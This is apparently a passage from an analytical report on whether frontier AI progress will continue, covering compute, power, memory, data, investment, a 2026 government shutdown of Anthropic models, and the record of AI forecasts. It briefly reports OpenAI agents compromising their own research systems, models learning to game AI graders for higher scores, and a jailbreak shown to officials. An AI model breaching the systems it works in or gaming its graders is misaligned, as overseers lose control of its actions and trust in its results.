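Developers have strong reasons to keep using these inputs. In September, OpenAI's best model led Anthropic's by only two points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. With a gap that small, a company that stopped improving its models could soon lose customers to its rival, along with the revenue that pays for its next models.

OpenAI's safety pause in the summer shows how hard it is to slow down work on one model without speeding up work on another. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after its agents compromised its research systems. In August it moved GPT-6 Astra into more secure research environments because of the model's hacking ability. In the workloads OpenAI analysed, the computing used for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in a week, but other models took up about 85% of the freed computing. OpenAI still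 announced GPT-6 Astra on 1 September.

Companies have also committed to hardware for models that don't exist yet. A one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so companies must order the computing for 2028 in 2026. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have the computing power of 3.7 million Nvidia H100 chips by January 2028, compared with 1.5 million at the largest known site in November 2026. OpenAI forecasts internally that its data-centre capacity will grow from 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to more than 10 in 2027.

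Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that some of the industry's current spending goes on leases and power contracts for future capacity. A company that signs these contracts has to pay for much of the capacity even if it doesn't use it. If it falls behind, it can rent its chips to a competitor, as xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did when it agreed to let Anthropic use its entire Colossus 1 data centre.

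The leading developers can also increase their computing power faster than the chip industry grows for a while, by taking a larger share of its output. The five developers with the most computing power probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Epoch AI gives an example in which Anthropic and OpenAI together start with 20% of the world's AI computing, and their computing grows a third faster than the total. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, chip production would limit them much more directly.

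### Which of the four claims does each cause support?

The by-product argument and competition mainly support the claim that rivals will match Mythos Preview. If ordinary work on coding and reasoning leads to the same skills, a rival doesn't need to discover a secret method. It still has to have enough computing power, and that requirement has so far favoured a few rich companies.

The claim that **later models will surpass the first powerful one** has the broadest support, because every input to AI progress contributes to it. A developer can make up for slow growth in one input with faster growth in another, as OpenAI did when it got 18 months of gains from one base model. Progress would stop only if growth in all the inputs weakened at about the same time.

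Efficiency matters most for the claim that **the ability will spread** to cheap and open-weight models. Suppose a developer has about a third of a leader's computing power and equally good methods. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the developer could reach the leader's present level in about six months without buying more chips. At threefold a year, it would need about a year. The six-month figure is close to the lag of four to seven months that most evaluators found for open-weight models in 2026. Falling prices then let more users afford the same ability.

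Hardware on order and AI-assisted research support the claim that stronger models will arrive soon. The hardware makes continued growth in computing power likely through about 2028, and AI assistance could shorten the time between models. It could also widen the gap between the leading companies and everyone else, since a company can use its strongest model for its own research before outsiders have access to it.

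## What could slow or stop them?

Developers can keep building stronger models only while they can get more chips, electricity, data and money, and while governments let them train. All of these except permission to train were already under strain in 2026. Most shortages would slow progress without stopping it, because developers can partly compensate with better methods. A long fall in investment or an international agreement to halt training could have a much larger effect.

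### Electricity and grid connections

Data centres could use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies, according to the International Energy Agency's (IEA) November 2026 outlook, reported in Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). They used 485 in 2025, according to the IEA's earlier report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, which also projected that consumption by AI-focused data centres would triple between 2025 and 2030. Tripling over that period means growth of about 25% a year, half the 50% growth of 2025.

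AI computing could still grow a lot even if electricity supply grew more slowly. Epoch AI has estimated that the leading AI chips become about 40% more energy-efficient every year, or about 5.4 times as efficient over five years. At that rate, three times the electricity would run about 16 times as much AI computing in 2030 as in 2025. Computing would then grow roughly 1.7-fold a year, well below the 2.6-fold growth that Epoch AI found in the world's raw computing capacity in a recent year.

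The IEA already allowed for bottlenecks in these projections. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026), a presentation for the agency, lists the main ones as gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, new transmission lines, memory and advanced chip packaging. Without these bottlenecks, the agency would have considered faster growth more likely.

Many planned AI data centres will probably never open. Morales (2026) reports in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* that the IEA counted 93 large AI sites with a planned capacity of around 50 gigawatts. Morales names power grids as the real bottleneck. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can support. Worldwide, more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects, including wind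 and solar farms and batteries as well as data centres, are waiting for a grid connection, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. The IEA thinks better grid technology and more flexible rules could allow up to 1,600 gigawatts of these projects to connect in the near term.

Some American developers are trying to avoid the queue by burning natural gas on site. But a site that relies on its own gas plant needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than it uses, to cope with breakdowns and sudden swings in demand. Turbines are also scarce, after orders rose by 70% in 2025. The IEA expects on-site gas to supply 15 to 27 gigawatts to data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States.

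### Memory and chip packaging

An AI processor needs very fast memory right beside it, or it spends most of its time waiting for data. Manufacturers stack memory chips into units called high-bandwidth memory and mount them next to the processor, a step known as advanced packaging. A shortage of memory or packaging means fewer finished AI chips, however many processors factories can make.

The IEA expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory to last until at least the end of 2027. Gangwar (2026) reported in December, in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*, that the market researcher IDC expects the broader memory shortage to last until at least the second half of 2028. Some industry sources expect the shortage to last until 2029 or 2030.

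So far, phone and computer buyers have borne much of the cost. Smartphone shipments fell by a record 22% in the third quarter of 2026, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026). IDC forecasts shipments of 953 million phones in 2027, down from 1.27 billion in 2025, and expects most new memory capacity to go to AI and servers first.

AI companies can't keep growing for long by taking memory from phones. Gangwar reports that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders already take about half of the available memory capacity. If AI companies took all the rest, their supply would only double, and then they would have to wait for new factories. Memory is therefore likely to slow the growth in computing before 2028, even though AI companies are served first.

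The shortage also affects who can run a large open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro privately. Expensive memory makes this harder for criminals, but also for hospitals and small banks that want to check their own software.

### How long a shortage takes to weaken a model

A model released today was trained on the chips its developer had some time ago. If memory makers deliver too little in early 2027, chip companies might ship fewer processors by the middle of the year, and new data centres would open half empty that autumn. A training run planned for then would start late or use fewer chips. After several months of training and testing, the delayed or weaker model would come out in 2028. Strong releases in late 2026 are therefore poor evidence that the memory shortage is harmless.

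Developers can lengthen this delay by moving chips from serving customers to training. Customers would then notice the shortage through higher prices or tighter usage limits before anyone saw weaker models.

The effect of a shortage also depends on how fast training methods improve. Suppose training compute grows 2.5-fold a year instead of fivefold. Progress would continue, but more slowly. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, effective compute would take about 17 months to grow 100-fold instead of 14. If efficiency grows only threefold a year, the same growth would take about 27 months instead of 20.

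### Diminishing returns and scarce data

Under the scaling law, each further cut in a model's prediction error multiplies the computing power needed. Developers have met this need mainly by spending more. If a training run cost $1 billion and costs kept rising 3.5-fold a year, a run five years later would cost about $525 billion, more than the roughly $400 billion that the largest technology companies together invested for all purposes in 2025. Growth in training budgets will almost certainly slow within a few years, and progress will then depend more on efficiency.

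Training data could also run short. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Will we run out of data?* that people have produced about 300 trillion tokens of public text good enough for training, allowing for some reuse of the same text. They projected that developers would exhaust this stock between 2026 and 2032 if trends at the time continued.

Developers can replace human text with text written by AI models, but training on it can badly damage a model. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on the output of earlier ones. The later models forgot rare cases and eventually produced nonsense. But the experiment did not filter out bad output, which developers can do wherever a computer can check the answer. For example, they can have a model attempt a programming problem a thousand times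 and train it only on the attempts that pass the tests. Much of the progress since late 2024 came from this kind of training, so a shortage of human text is unlikely to stop progress in subjects with checkable answers.

### Tasks that are hard to check

No program can reliably grade a research plan or a piece of strategic advice. Developers can pay experts to grade them, which is slow and expensive, or use another AI model as the grader. The model being trained may then learn to get higher grades without doing better work.

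A related problem is that long tasks produce feedback slowly. If a task takes a model ten hours and is graded only at the end, the same chips produce a tenth as many results as they would with one-hour tasks. Developers can reward intermediate steps, but someone has to decide which steps count as progress. This is a good reason to expect time horizons to grow more slowly as tasks stretch to weeks and months, although METR's November assessment still found fast growth.

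The limit is much weaker for hacking, where a program can check the result. Progress could therefore slow in research and management but continue in hacking, the ability that made Mythos Preview worrying. The difficulty of checking results might still slow progress in hacking indirectly, by making AI models less useful for designing their successors.

### Why an S-curve looks exponential at first

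An S-curve starts with steady doubling, then flattens as it approaches a ceiling. Many technologies have followed one, and sceptics often argue that AI will too. METR's data can't rule this out.

Two hypothetical models of progress both start with a time horizon of one hour. In one, the horizon doubles every period without end. In the other, it approaches a ceiling of 1,000 hours, about six months of full-time work. The Second model follows the curve H = 1,000 / (1 + 999 × 2^(−n)), where H is the horizon in hours and n is the number of periods.

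| Periods | Exponential (hours) | S-curve (hours) | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| 4 | 16 | 15.8 | 1.5% |
| 6 | 64 | 60 | 6% |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 20% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 51% |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 | 80% |

After six periods the curves differ by only 6%, which is too little for any evaluator to detect with measurements as rough as METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. Even a 20% difference after eight periods would be easy to miss. With a doubling time of 4.2 months, eight periods are almost three years.

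The argument shows that a ceiling could exist, but not where it would be. If the ceiling were 100,000 hours instead of 1,000, the two curves would still agree to within about 1% after ten periods. To predict a slowdown soon, a sceptic needs a reason to think the ceiling is near, such as a shortage of data or a method that has stopped working.

Progress can also continue after one method reaches its ceiling if another is still near the bottom of its S-curve. This is roughly what happened after late 2024.

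### Two earlier claims of a plateau

In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next model, code-named Orion, was a smaller improvement on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported disappointing results at Google and Anthropic too. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start his own company, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a mass of text, had levelled off. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, took the reports as confirmation that such models had reached diminishing returns.

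The reports were probably right about pre-training. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and it was a modest improvement for its size. But in December 2024 OpenAI had already announced o3, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length. OpenAI reported that o3 solved about 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark on which earlier models had solved less than 2%. Epoch AI later measured about 10% for the public version, which was still several times the previous best.

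The second claim followed the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025. Marcus called the model overhyped and underwhelming. Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, asked in The New Yorker whether AI might not get much better than this. They had some evidence. After more than two years of anticipation, GPT-5 was only a little ahead of o3 and the best rival models on many tests, and it made embarrassing mistakes on simple requests.

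However, o3 had come out only four months earlier, so a small gain over it was consistent with fast progress. The gain over GPT-4, released in March 2023, was large. In METR's original tests, GPT-4 had a 50% time horizon of about five minutes and GPT-5 had one of 2 hours 17 minutes. The time horizon therefore doubled about every six months, close to the long-run trend.

Later models settled the matter. METR's revised task set raised the estimate of GPT-5's time horizon to about three and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released six months after GPT-5, reached about 12 hours on the same tasks, and even the bottom of its wide confidence interval was above GPT-5's estimate. Mythos Preview followed two months later.

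In both cases the sceptics noticed something true about one method or one release but generalised too far. Their mistakes don't prove that the next sceptical claim will be wrong.

### What a fall in investment would do

The IEA expected capital spending by the largest technology companies to rise by another 75% in 2026, to roughly $700 billion. It notes that data centres have become too expensive for these companies to finance on their own. They now need lenders and investors, whose willingness to fund them depends on the returns they expect from AI. If markets crashed, as some investors fear, this funding could disappear quickly, although the chips already installed would remain for much longer.

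Most models already in training would still be finished. By the time a run starts, its developer has bought or leased the chips and secured the electricity, so cancelling it saves little. The main exception would be a developer that rents its chips and can no longer pay for them.

A collapse in lending would affect models planned two years ahead much more than those due sooner. Suppose it happened in January 2027. Companies would probably finish many of the data centres they had ordered in 2026 for delivery in 2028, because a nearly complete site is worth more than an abandoned one. But they would drop many of the orders they had planned for 2027, so the largest gap in computing power would appear in 2029.

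A crash would also make computing cheaper for the companies that survived. After the telecoms crash of 2001, fibre-optic networks sold for a fraction of what they had cost to build. AI chips lose much of their value within a few years, unlike fibre, so the benefit would not last as long. Developers could also keep improving their methods on the chips they had, but they would run fewer experiments and so find improvements more slowly.

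A fall in investment would slow progress, perhaps for several years. It could also reduce the number of companies at the frontier, because OpenAI and Anthropic depend far more on outside money than Google and Meta, which can pay for models out of advertising revenue. Such a fall would weaken the claim that rivals will keep matching one another more than the claim that later models will be stronger.

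### The June 2026 shutdown

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Mythos 5, the US government ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, the public version of the same system. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) notes that the order did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic nevertheless switched off both models for every customer, saying this was the only way to be sure of complying. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called it unprecedented for government intervention to take a leading model away from people already using it.

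Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that someone had shown officials a way to jailbreak Fable 5. It had seen a demonstration that uncovered a few minor, already known flaws, and said other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find such flaws without a jailbreak. Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in this account, but it also conceded that no developer could yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

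The government lifted the restriction in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026). Four days later it dropped the export licence requirement for both models, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Anthropic added a filter to block attempts to build exploits and restored access in stages. Public access began to return on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

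Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce. The rules for the next model were no clearer. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that OpenAI had just limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers at the government's request.

These measures restricted access but had little visible effect on progress. OpenAI announced the much stronger GPT-6 Astra two months later. A developer can still use a withheld model to write code and run experiments for its successor, and a thief could still steal the weights. Outsiders who see only public releases might also think progress has stalled when developers are withholding a series of models.

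A longer restriction could slow development itself. If a developer's foreign researchers could not use its strongest model for a year, they would work more slowly on the next one. The developer would also lose revenue it needs for chips. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". That warning was about releases, but few companies could keep paying to develop models they were not allowed to sell.

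The shutdown also gave foreign customers a reason to avoid closed American models. Hazell (2026), who works at the University of Bristol's supercomputing centre, wrote in *UK Sovereign AI* that British firms had started building on a model and then lost it overnight because of a decision made in another country. A restriction meant to contain a dangerous ability could therefore push some such firms towards open-weight models, which no government can switch off.

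### Calls for a pause

Richard Moore, the former head of Britain's foreign intelligence service MI6, has called for "slowing things down just enough" for governments and businesses to deal with models like Mythos 5. But he also said that OpenAI and Chinese developers would be in the same position as Anthropic, according to *Former MI6 chief urges AI slowdown*. If he is right, a pause by one company, or even one country, would mostly change who develops the next powerful models first.

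Earlier appeals had little effect on training. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, published an open letter asking all developers to pause training of models stronger than GPT-4 for six months. No leading developer announced such a pause. In October 2025 the institute organised a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it. Governments have also asked for narrower pauses. For example, the US National Security Agency reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt their research on cryptography.

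*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that considers superintelligence an extinction risk, proposes to address the problem of rivals through a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would limit the size of training runs and track AI chips to check that everyone complied. Large data centres are hard to hide, and the IEA already follows their construction by satellite.

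Better training methods are harder to control than computing power. If governments capped training compute at today's level and efficiency still grew tenfold a year, then after one year a developer could stay under the cap and train a model that would take ten times as much compute today. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap or restrict research into better methods, which is why MIRI's proposal includes research restrictions. A treaty limiting both compute and research could stop progress at the frontier if the countries with advanced chips joined and complied. No such treaty existed in 2026, and the strongest measure any government took against a frontier model lasted less than three weeks.

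## How accurate have past forecasts of AI progress been?

Since 2021, most forecasters have underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, although a few prominent ones have overestimated it. Those who announced a plateau in 2024 and 2025 were wrong, but that alone doesn't make those who forecast more powerful models reliable. The record is good enough to justify taking forecasts of stronger models within a year seriously, but there is almost no record for judging forecasts for 2030 or 2040.

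### How long earlier leads lasted

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and held back the full version because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. Six months later two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a copy of the same size, trained with about $50,000 worth of free cloud computing. GPT-4 stayed ahead for about a year, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, led for about four months, until DeepSeek published the open-weight model R1.

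| Leading model | Announced | Matched by a loose standard | Matched by a strict standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | Grover, a news-writing model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, May 2019 (3.5 months) | Gokaslan and Cohen's copy, August 2019 (6 months) |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Google's Gemini Ultra, December 2023 (9 months) | Claude 3 Opus, March 2024 (12 months) |
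| o1 | September 2024 | DeepSeek's R1-Lite-Preview, November 2024 (2 months) | DeepSeek's R1, January 2025 (4 months) |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | GPT-5.5, April 2026 (3 weeks) | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 (5 months) |

The median lead is about three months by the loose standard and five and a half by the strict one. Even by the strict standard, three of the four leads ended within about six months.

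Whether one model has matched another depends heavily on how people test them. Google reported that Gemini Ultra scored 90.0% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 86.4% for GPT-4. But Google had sampled 32 answers to each question, and under the usual conditions Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%. The size of a lead also depends on which version of the older model is counted. R1 roughly equalled the o1 that OpenAI released in December 2024, which was much better than the September preview. Counting from December, the lead was less than seven weeks. Launch dates can also understate a lead. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 by August 2022, seven months before announcing it.

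Four cases can't establish much, especially when they are famous ones and the models were ahead at different things, from fluent writing to hacking. The table also omits leads that nobody has ended yet, which makes leads look shorter than they are. Even if the next lead is of the same kind as these four, it has a one in five chance of outlasting them all, because each of the five is equally likely to be the longest. A lead of more than a year would therefore be unusual but not shocking.

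### Benjamin Todd's scoring of 18 months of forecasts

Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the career advice charity 80,000 Hours and now writes about AI, checked 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He found that the general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

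Many of the forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and also scored his own answers.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score by the end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
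| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help at the end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| Year AI solves an open mathematics problem like the Millennium Prize Problems | AI researchers: about 2054 | 2026 |

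The largest error was in mathematics. More than 1,000 AI researchers answered the last question in December 2024, and their median forecast was off by about 28 years. Todd himself had given a 7% chance of such a solution by the end of 2027. The LEAP experts also expected far slower progress on FrontierMath than occurred. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported that the median expert expected a score of 75% by 2030 and that only 23% expected 90% or more by then.

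Todd's method makes underestimates easier to find than overestimates. In October 2026 he could already show that a forecast for December was too low, but he could rarely show that one was too high, because two months remained. For example, he thinks his own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high.

The work question is also weaker evidence than it looks. Murphy and colleagues showed the panel a starting figure of 2%, from an early version of an economics paper. A later version put the share in November 2024 at between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. If the midpoint is right and Todd's 5.7% is comparable, AI's share of work grew by about 40%. The panel expected it to double, so it would have overestimated the growth even though it underestimated the level.

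Todd may be too generous to company leaders. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026), an unsigned website, counts several of their predictions for 2025 as failures, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human. The site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, so its failure rate is weak evidence about leaders in general. But a prediction by Anthropic's Dario Amodei roughly fits Todd's rule of thumb that what leaders expected within six months took six to 18 months. In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Fourteen months later, Claude was writing just over 80% of the new code at Anthropic itself.

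### What the original forecasting studies found

Forecasters were underestimating AI progress well before the period Todd scored. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, ran contests between 2021 and 2023 in which people forecast benchmark scores. On MATH, a set of competition problems, forecasters expected the best score to rise from about 7% to 13% in a year, but it rose to 50%. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), superforecasters made the largest errors, and their forecasts were still too low in the second year, when those of machine-learning researchers had improved. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) instead reports that experts were further off than forecasters, so the ranking of the groups is less certain than the finding that forecasts were too low.

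A larger tournament in 2022 had 169 participants. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 tournament questions that have known answers. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it an 8.6% chance. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

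The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. So a general distrust of new technology does not explain their mistake about AI.

Todd's "almost everyone" leaves out an important exception. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analysed a survey of 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2040. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They forecast 88% on SWE-bench Verified, but the best model reached only 80.9%. Their largest benchmark error was on Cybench, a set of professional hacking puzzles, where they forecast 62% and models reached 82%. Some had expected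 developers to avoid publishing high scores for fear of scrutiny.

The best-known forecast to overestimate the pace of progress is *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI automates AI research during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that progress on its numerical predictions was at 65% of the scenario's pace. In August 2026, with more data, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the figure at 70% to 90%. At that pace, a step that takes 12 months in the scenario would take 13 to 17 months, which is a smaller error than most of the cautious forecasters made.

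### Why forecasters were usually too slow

Many people can see an exponential trend and still not believe that it will continue, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* shows. In late April and early May 2026, the LEAP experts' median forecast was that the 80% time horizon would grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling about every 6.8 months. If the horizon instead doubled every 4.2 months, the rate the AI Security Institute had calculated for recent models, it would reach about 5.6 hours. By Todd's account, a model had already reached three hours in April. This was presumably Mythos Preview, which METR did not add to its chart until May, so the panel's forecast for December may have been out of date before the survey closed.

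Todd made a similar mistake in early 2025. He couldn't tell whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low benchmark scores. A model that goes from 2% to 4% has doubled its score. If the score keeps doubling, it reaches 64% after four more steps, whereas someone who expects two more points each time will forecast 12%.

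Badly designed questions made some of the errors worse. In Steinhardt's first contest, the entry form limited how much uncertainty people could express. One forecaster, commenting on *AI forecasting one year in*, thought there was a 40% chance that a wider limit would have brought the true MMLU score inside the forecast range. In the 2025 survey, the revenue question gave a four-month-old starting figure of $4.7 billion, although the companies were earning about $6.4 billion by the time of the survey. But Epoch AI calculated that even someone who started from the right figure and expected revenue to triple would have forecast only $19.2 billion, compared with the actual result of $30.4 billion.

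LEAP's question about a plateau was ambiguous in a different way. Murphy and colleagues reported that the average expert saw a 28% chance of AI staying close to its current level until 2030. But they had asked which scenario the panel would say in 2030 had happened, so the answers were forecasts of the panel's opinion. According to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after criticism of how it had interpreted the answers. The 28% is therefore weak evidence that experts expected progress to stop.

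Finally, benchmark scores rose faster than practical work changed. Models' failures at ordinary office tasks gave forecasters some reason to doubt that AI would soon solve research mathematics, but that doubt proved wrong. Anyone who forecast the benchmarks correctly and then expected mass unemployment was also wrong. Todd had predicted that most of the economy would carry on as normal for a while, and he still sees no large effect on employment or GDP. The main exception is revenue, which grew faster than even very optimistic forecasters expected.

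### How far does the series of models lead?

Forecasters now disagree less about whether stronger models will arrive than about how capable they will become. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued for a year and a half that models lacked the basic ability to learn on the job, but he announced in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that he had changed his mind. Earlier that year, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

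Patel's main argument is an analogy with mathematics, where AI solved hard open problems by persisting and connecting ideas from many fields, although it still showed little sign of being able to ask deep new questions. He thinks AI research needs such questions even less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand why a result is true, but an AI company mainly wants to know whether a change makes training work better, which an experiment can answer. The analogy works well for small, quick experiments but less well for large training runs, where a single answer can take months and a great deal of computing power.

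Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait than Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. The two debated on Patel's podcast. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

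The key question is whether AI can keep improving itself without more chips or new outside data, fast enough to fit perhaps ten years of progress into six months. Erdil accepts that this could happen but thinks there is too little evidence to consider it likely.

Patel and Erdil can both accept that Mythos Preview was the first of many. Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 models will be able to beat any game sold on the online shop Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. His view implies a longer series of models than Patel's, because developers would have another 14 years to release stronger ones before they automated everything.

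### Do forecasters' interests distort their forecasts?

People who work for or invest in AI companies, as James Wise does, benefit when others expect rapid progress, because that expectation attracts money and staff. But self-interest can also lead people to underestimate the pace of progress. Anthropic's estimate that rivals would need six to 18 months to catch up made Anthropic look good, and OpenAI caught up near the short end of that range.

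The LEAP results suggest that working in the industry doesn't distort forecasts much. Murphy and colleagues included technical staff from the leading AI companies, and found only small differences between the forecasts of people in industry, computer scientists, economists and policy specialists. Erdil also works for a leading AI company and has one of the longer timelines in the debate. However, a chief executive speaking to investors has stronger reasons to exaggerate than a panellist answering a survey.

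People outside the AI companies have interests too. Kokotajlo and his colleagues campaign for a slowdown, and forecasting that powerful AI will arrive soon makes their case more urgent. Sceptics can build an audience through their scepticism. Luu's *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* examines the record of Zitron, a well-known critic who called Meta "kind of a dying company" in November 2024. Meta's revenue then grew by 22% in 2025. A forecaster's past results are a better guide to their reliability than their employer is, as long as the forecasts had numbers and dates.

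### Should forecasters now adjust upward?

Forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress, across several groups and at least five years. This is some reason to expect faster progress than a new forecast predicts, but the errors are not independent. The same few advances, especially reasoning models, raised the scores on most of these tests at once, so ten underestimates may amount to only two or three separate surprises.

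Many forecasters have also corrected themselves already. Todd says that he had fixed his two main mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved. In the spring 2026 survey, superforecasters expected models to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did. Correcting forecasts like these again risks counting the same evidence twice.

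People who expected a sudden jump in AI progress have been wrong before. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reports having seen reasonable arguments that models might reach a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5, the best model at the time, reached less than a third of that. Progress did speed up, with time horizons doubling around every 135 days in 2025 compared with every 185 in 2024, but by far less than those arguments had suggested.

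The *AI 2027* team may now be overcorrecting. In August 2026, Lifland's median date for AI that can replace a company's programmers was January 2030. In November, all the forecasters in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) expected a harder milestone, AI that outperforms the best human research teams, to arrive during 2027. The biggest reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. Their most aggressive model had given a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance, so they were right to revise their forecasts. But METR's estimate is very uncertain, and the forecasts, which moved by more than two years in three months, could move back just as quickly.

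A safer correction is to take the recent trend as the central forecast and allow for large errors on both sides. In the 2022 tournament, neither individual forecasters nor the group's median beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, partly because many of the questions were about things that change slowly. Even a good short-term record is little help in judging someone's forecasts about later decades. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their views on the risks humanity faces by 2100.

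## How does a succession of powerful models change systemic risk?

A series of powerful models raises systemic risk if each one gives attackers more openings than defenders can close before the next arrives. If defenders close them faster, the risk can fall even as the models improve. The number of models matters as well as the strength of each. Banco de España's *Financial stability implications of technological disruption in cyber security* (2026) argued in the spring that even if Mythos Preview was no better than the alternatives, several tools with advanced abilities would probably emerge, making such tools more widely used and more important to the whole system.

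### From one weakness to a failing system

*Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, a June 2026 IMF note by Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, argues that AI could threaten finance mainly by letting attackers find and exploit familiar kinds of weakness faster and in many more places at once, rather than by enabling new kinds of attack.

Shared software is the most direct channel. Banks run the same operating systems and open-source libraries, so one flaw can expose all of them. Suppose each of 20 banks has a 5% chance of an outage in a given month. If the outages are independent, the chance that five or more banks go down in the same month is about 0.3%. If every outage comes from a flaw in one program they all use, there is a 5% chance that all 20 go down together. Both cases average one outage a month, so a supervisor who looked only at the average would miss the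 difference.

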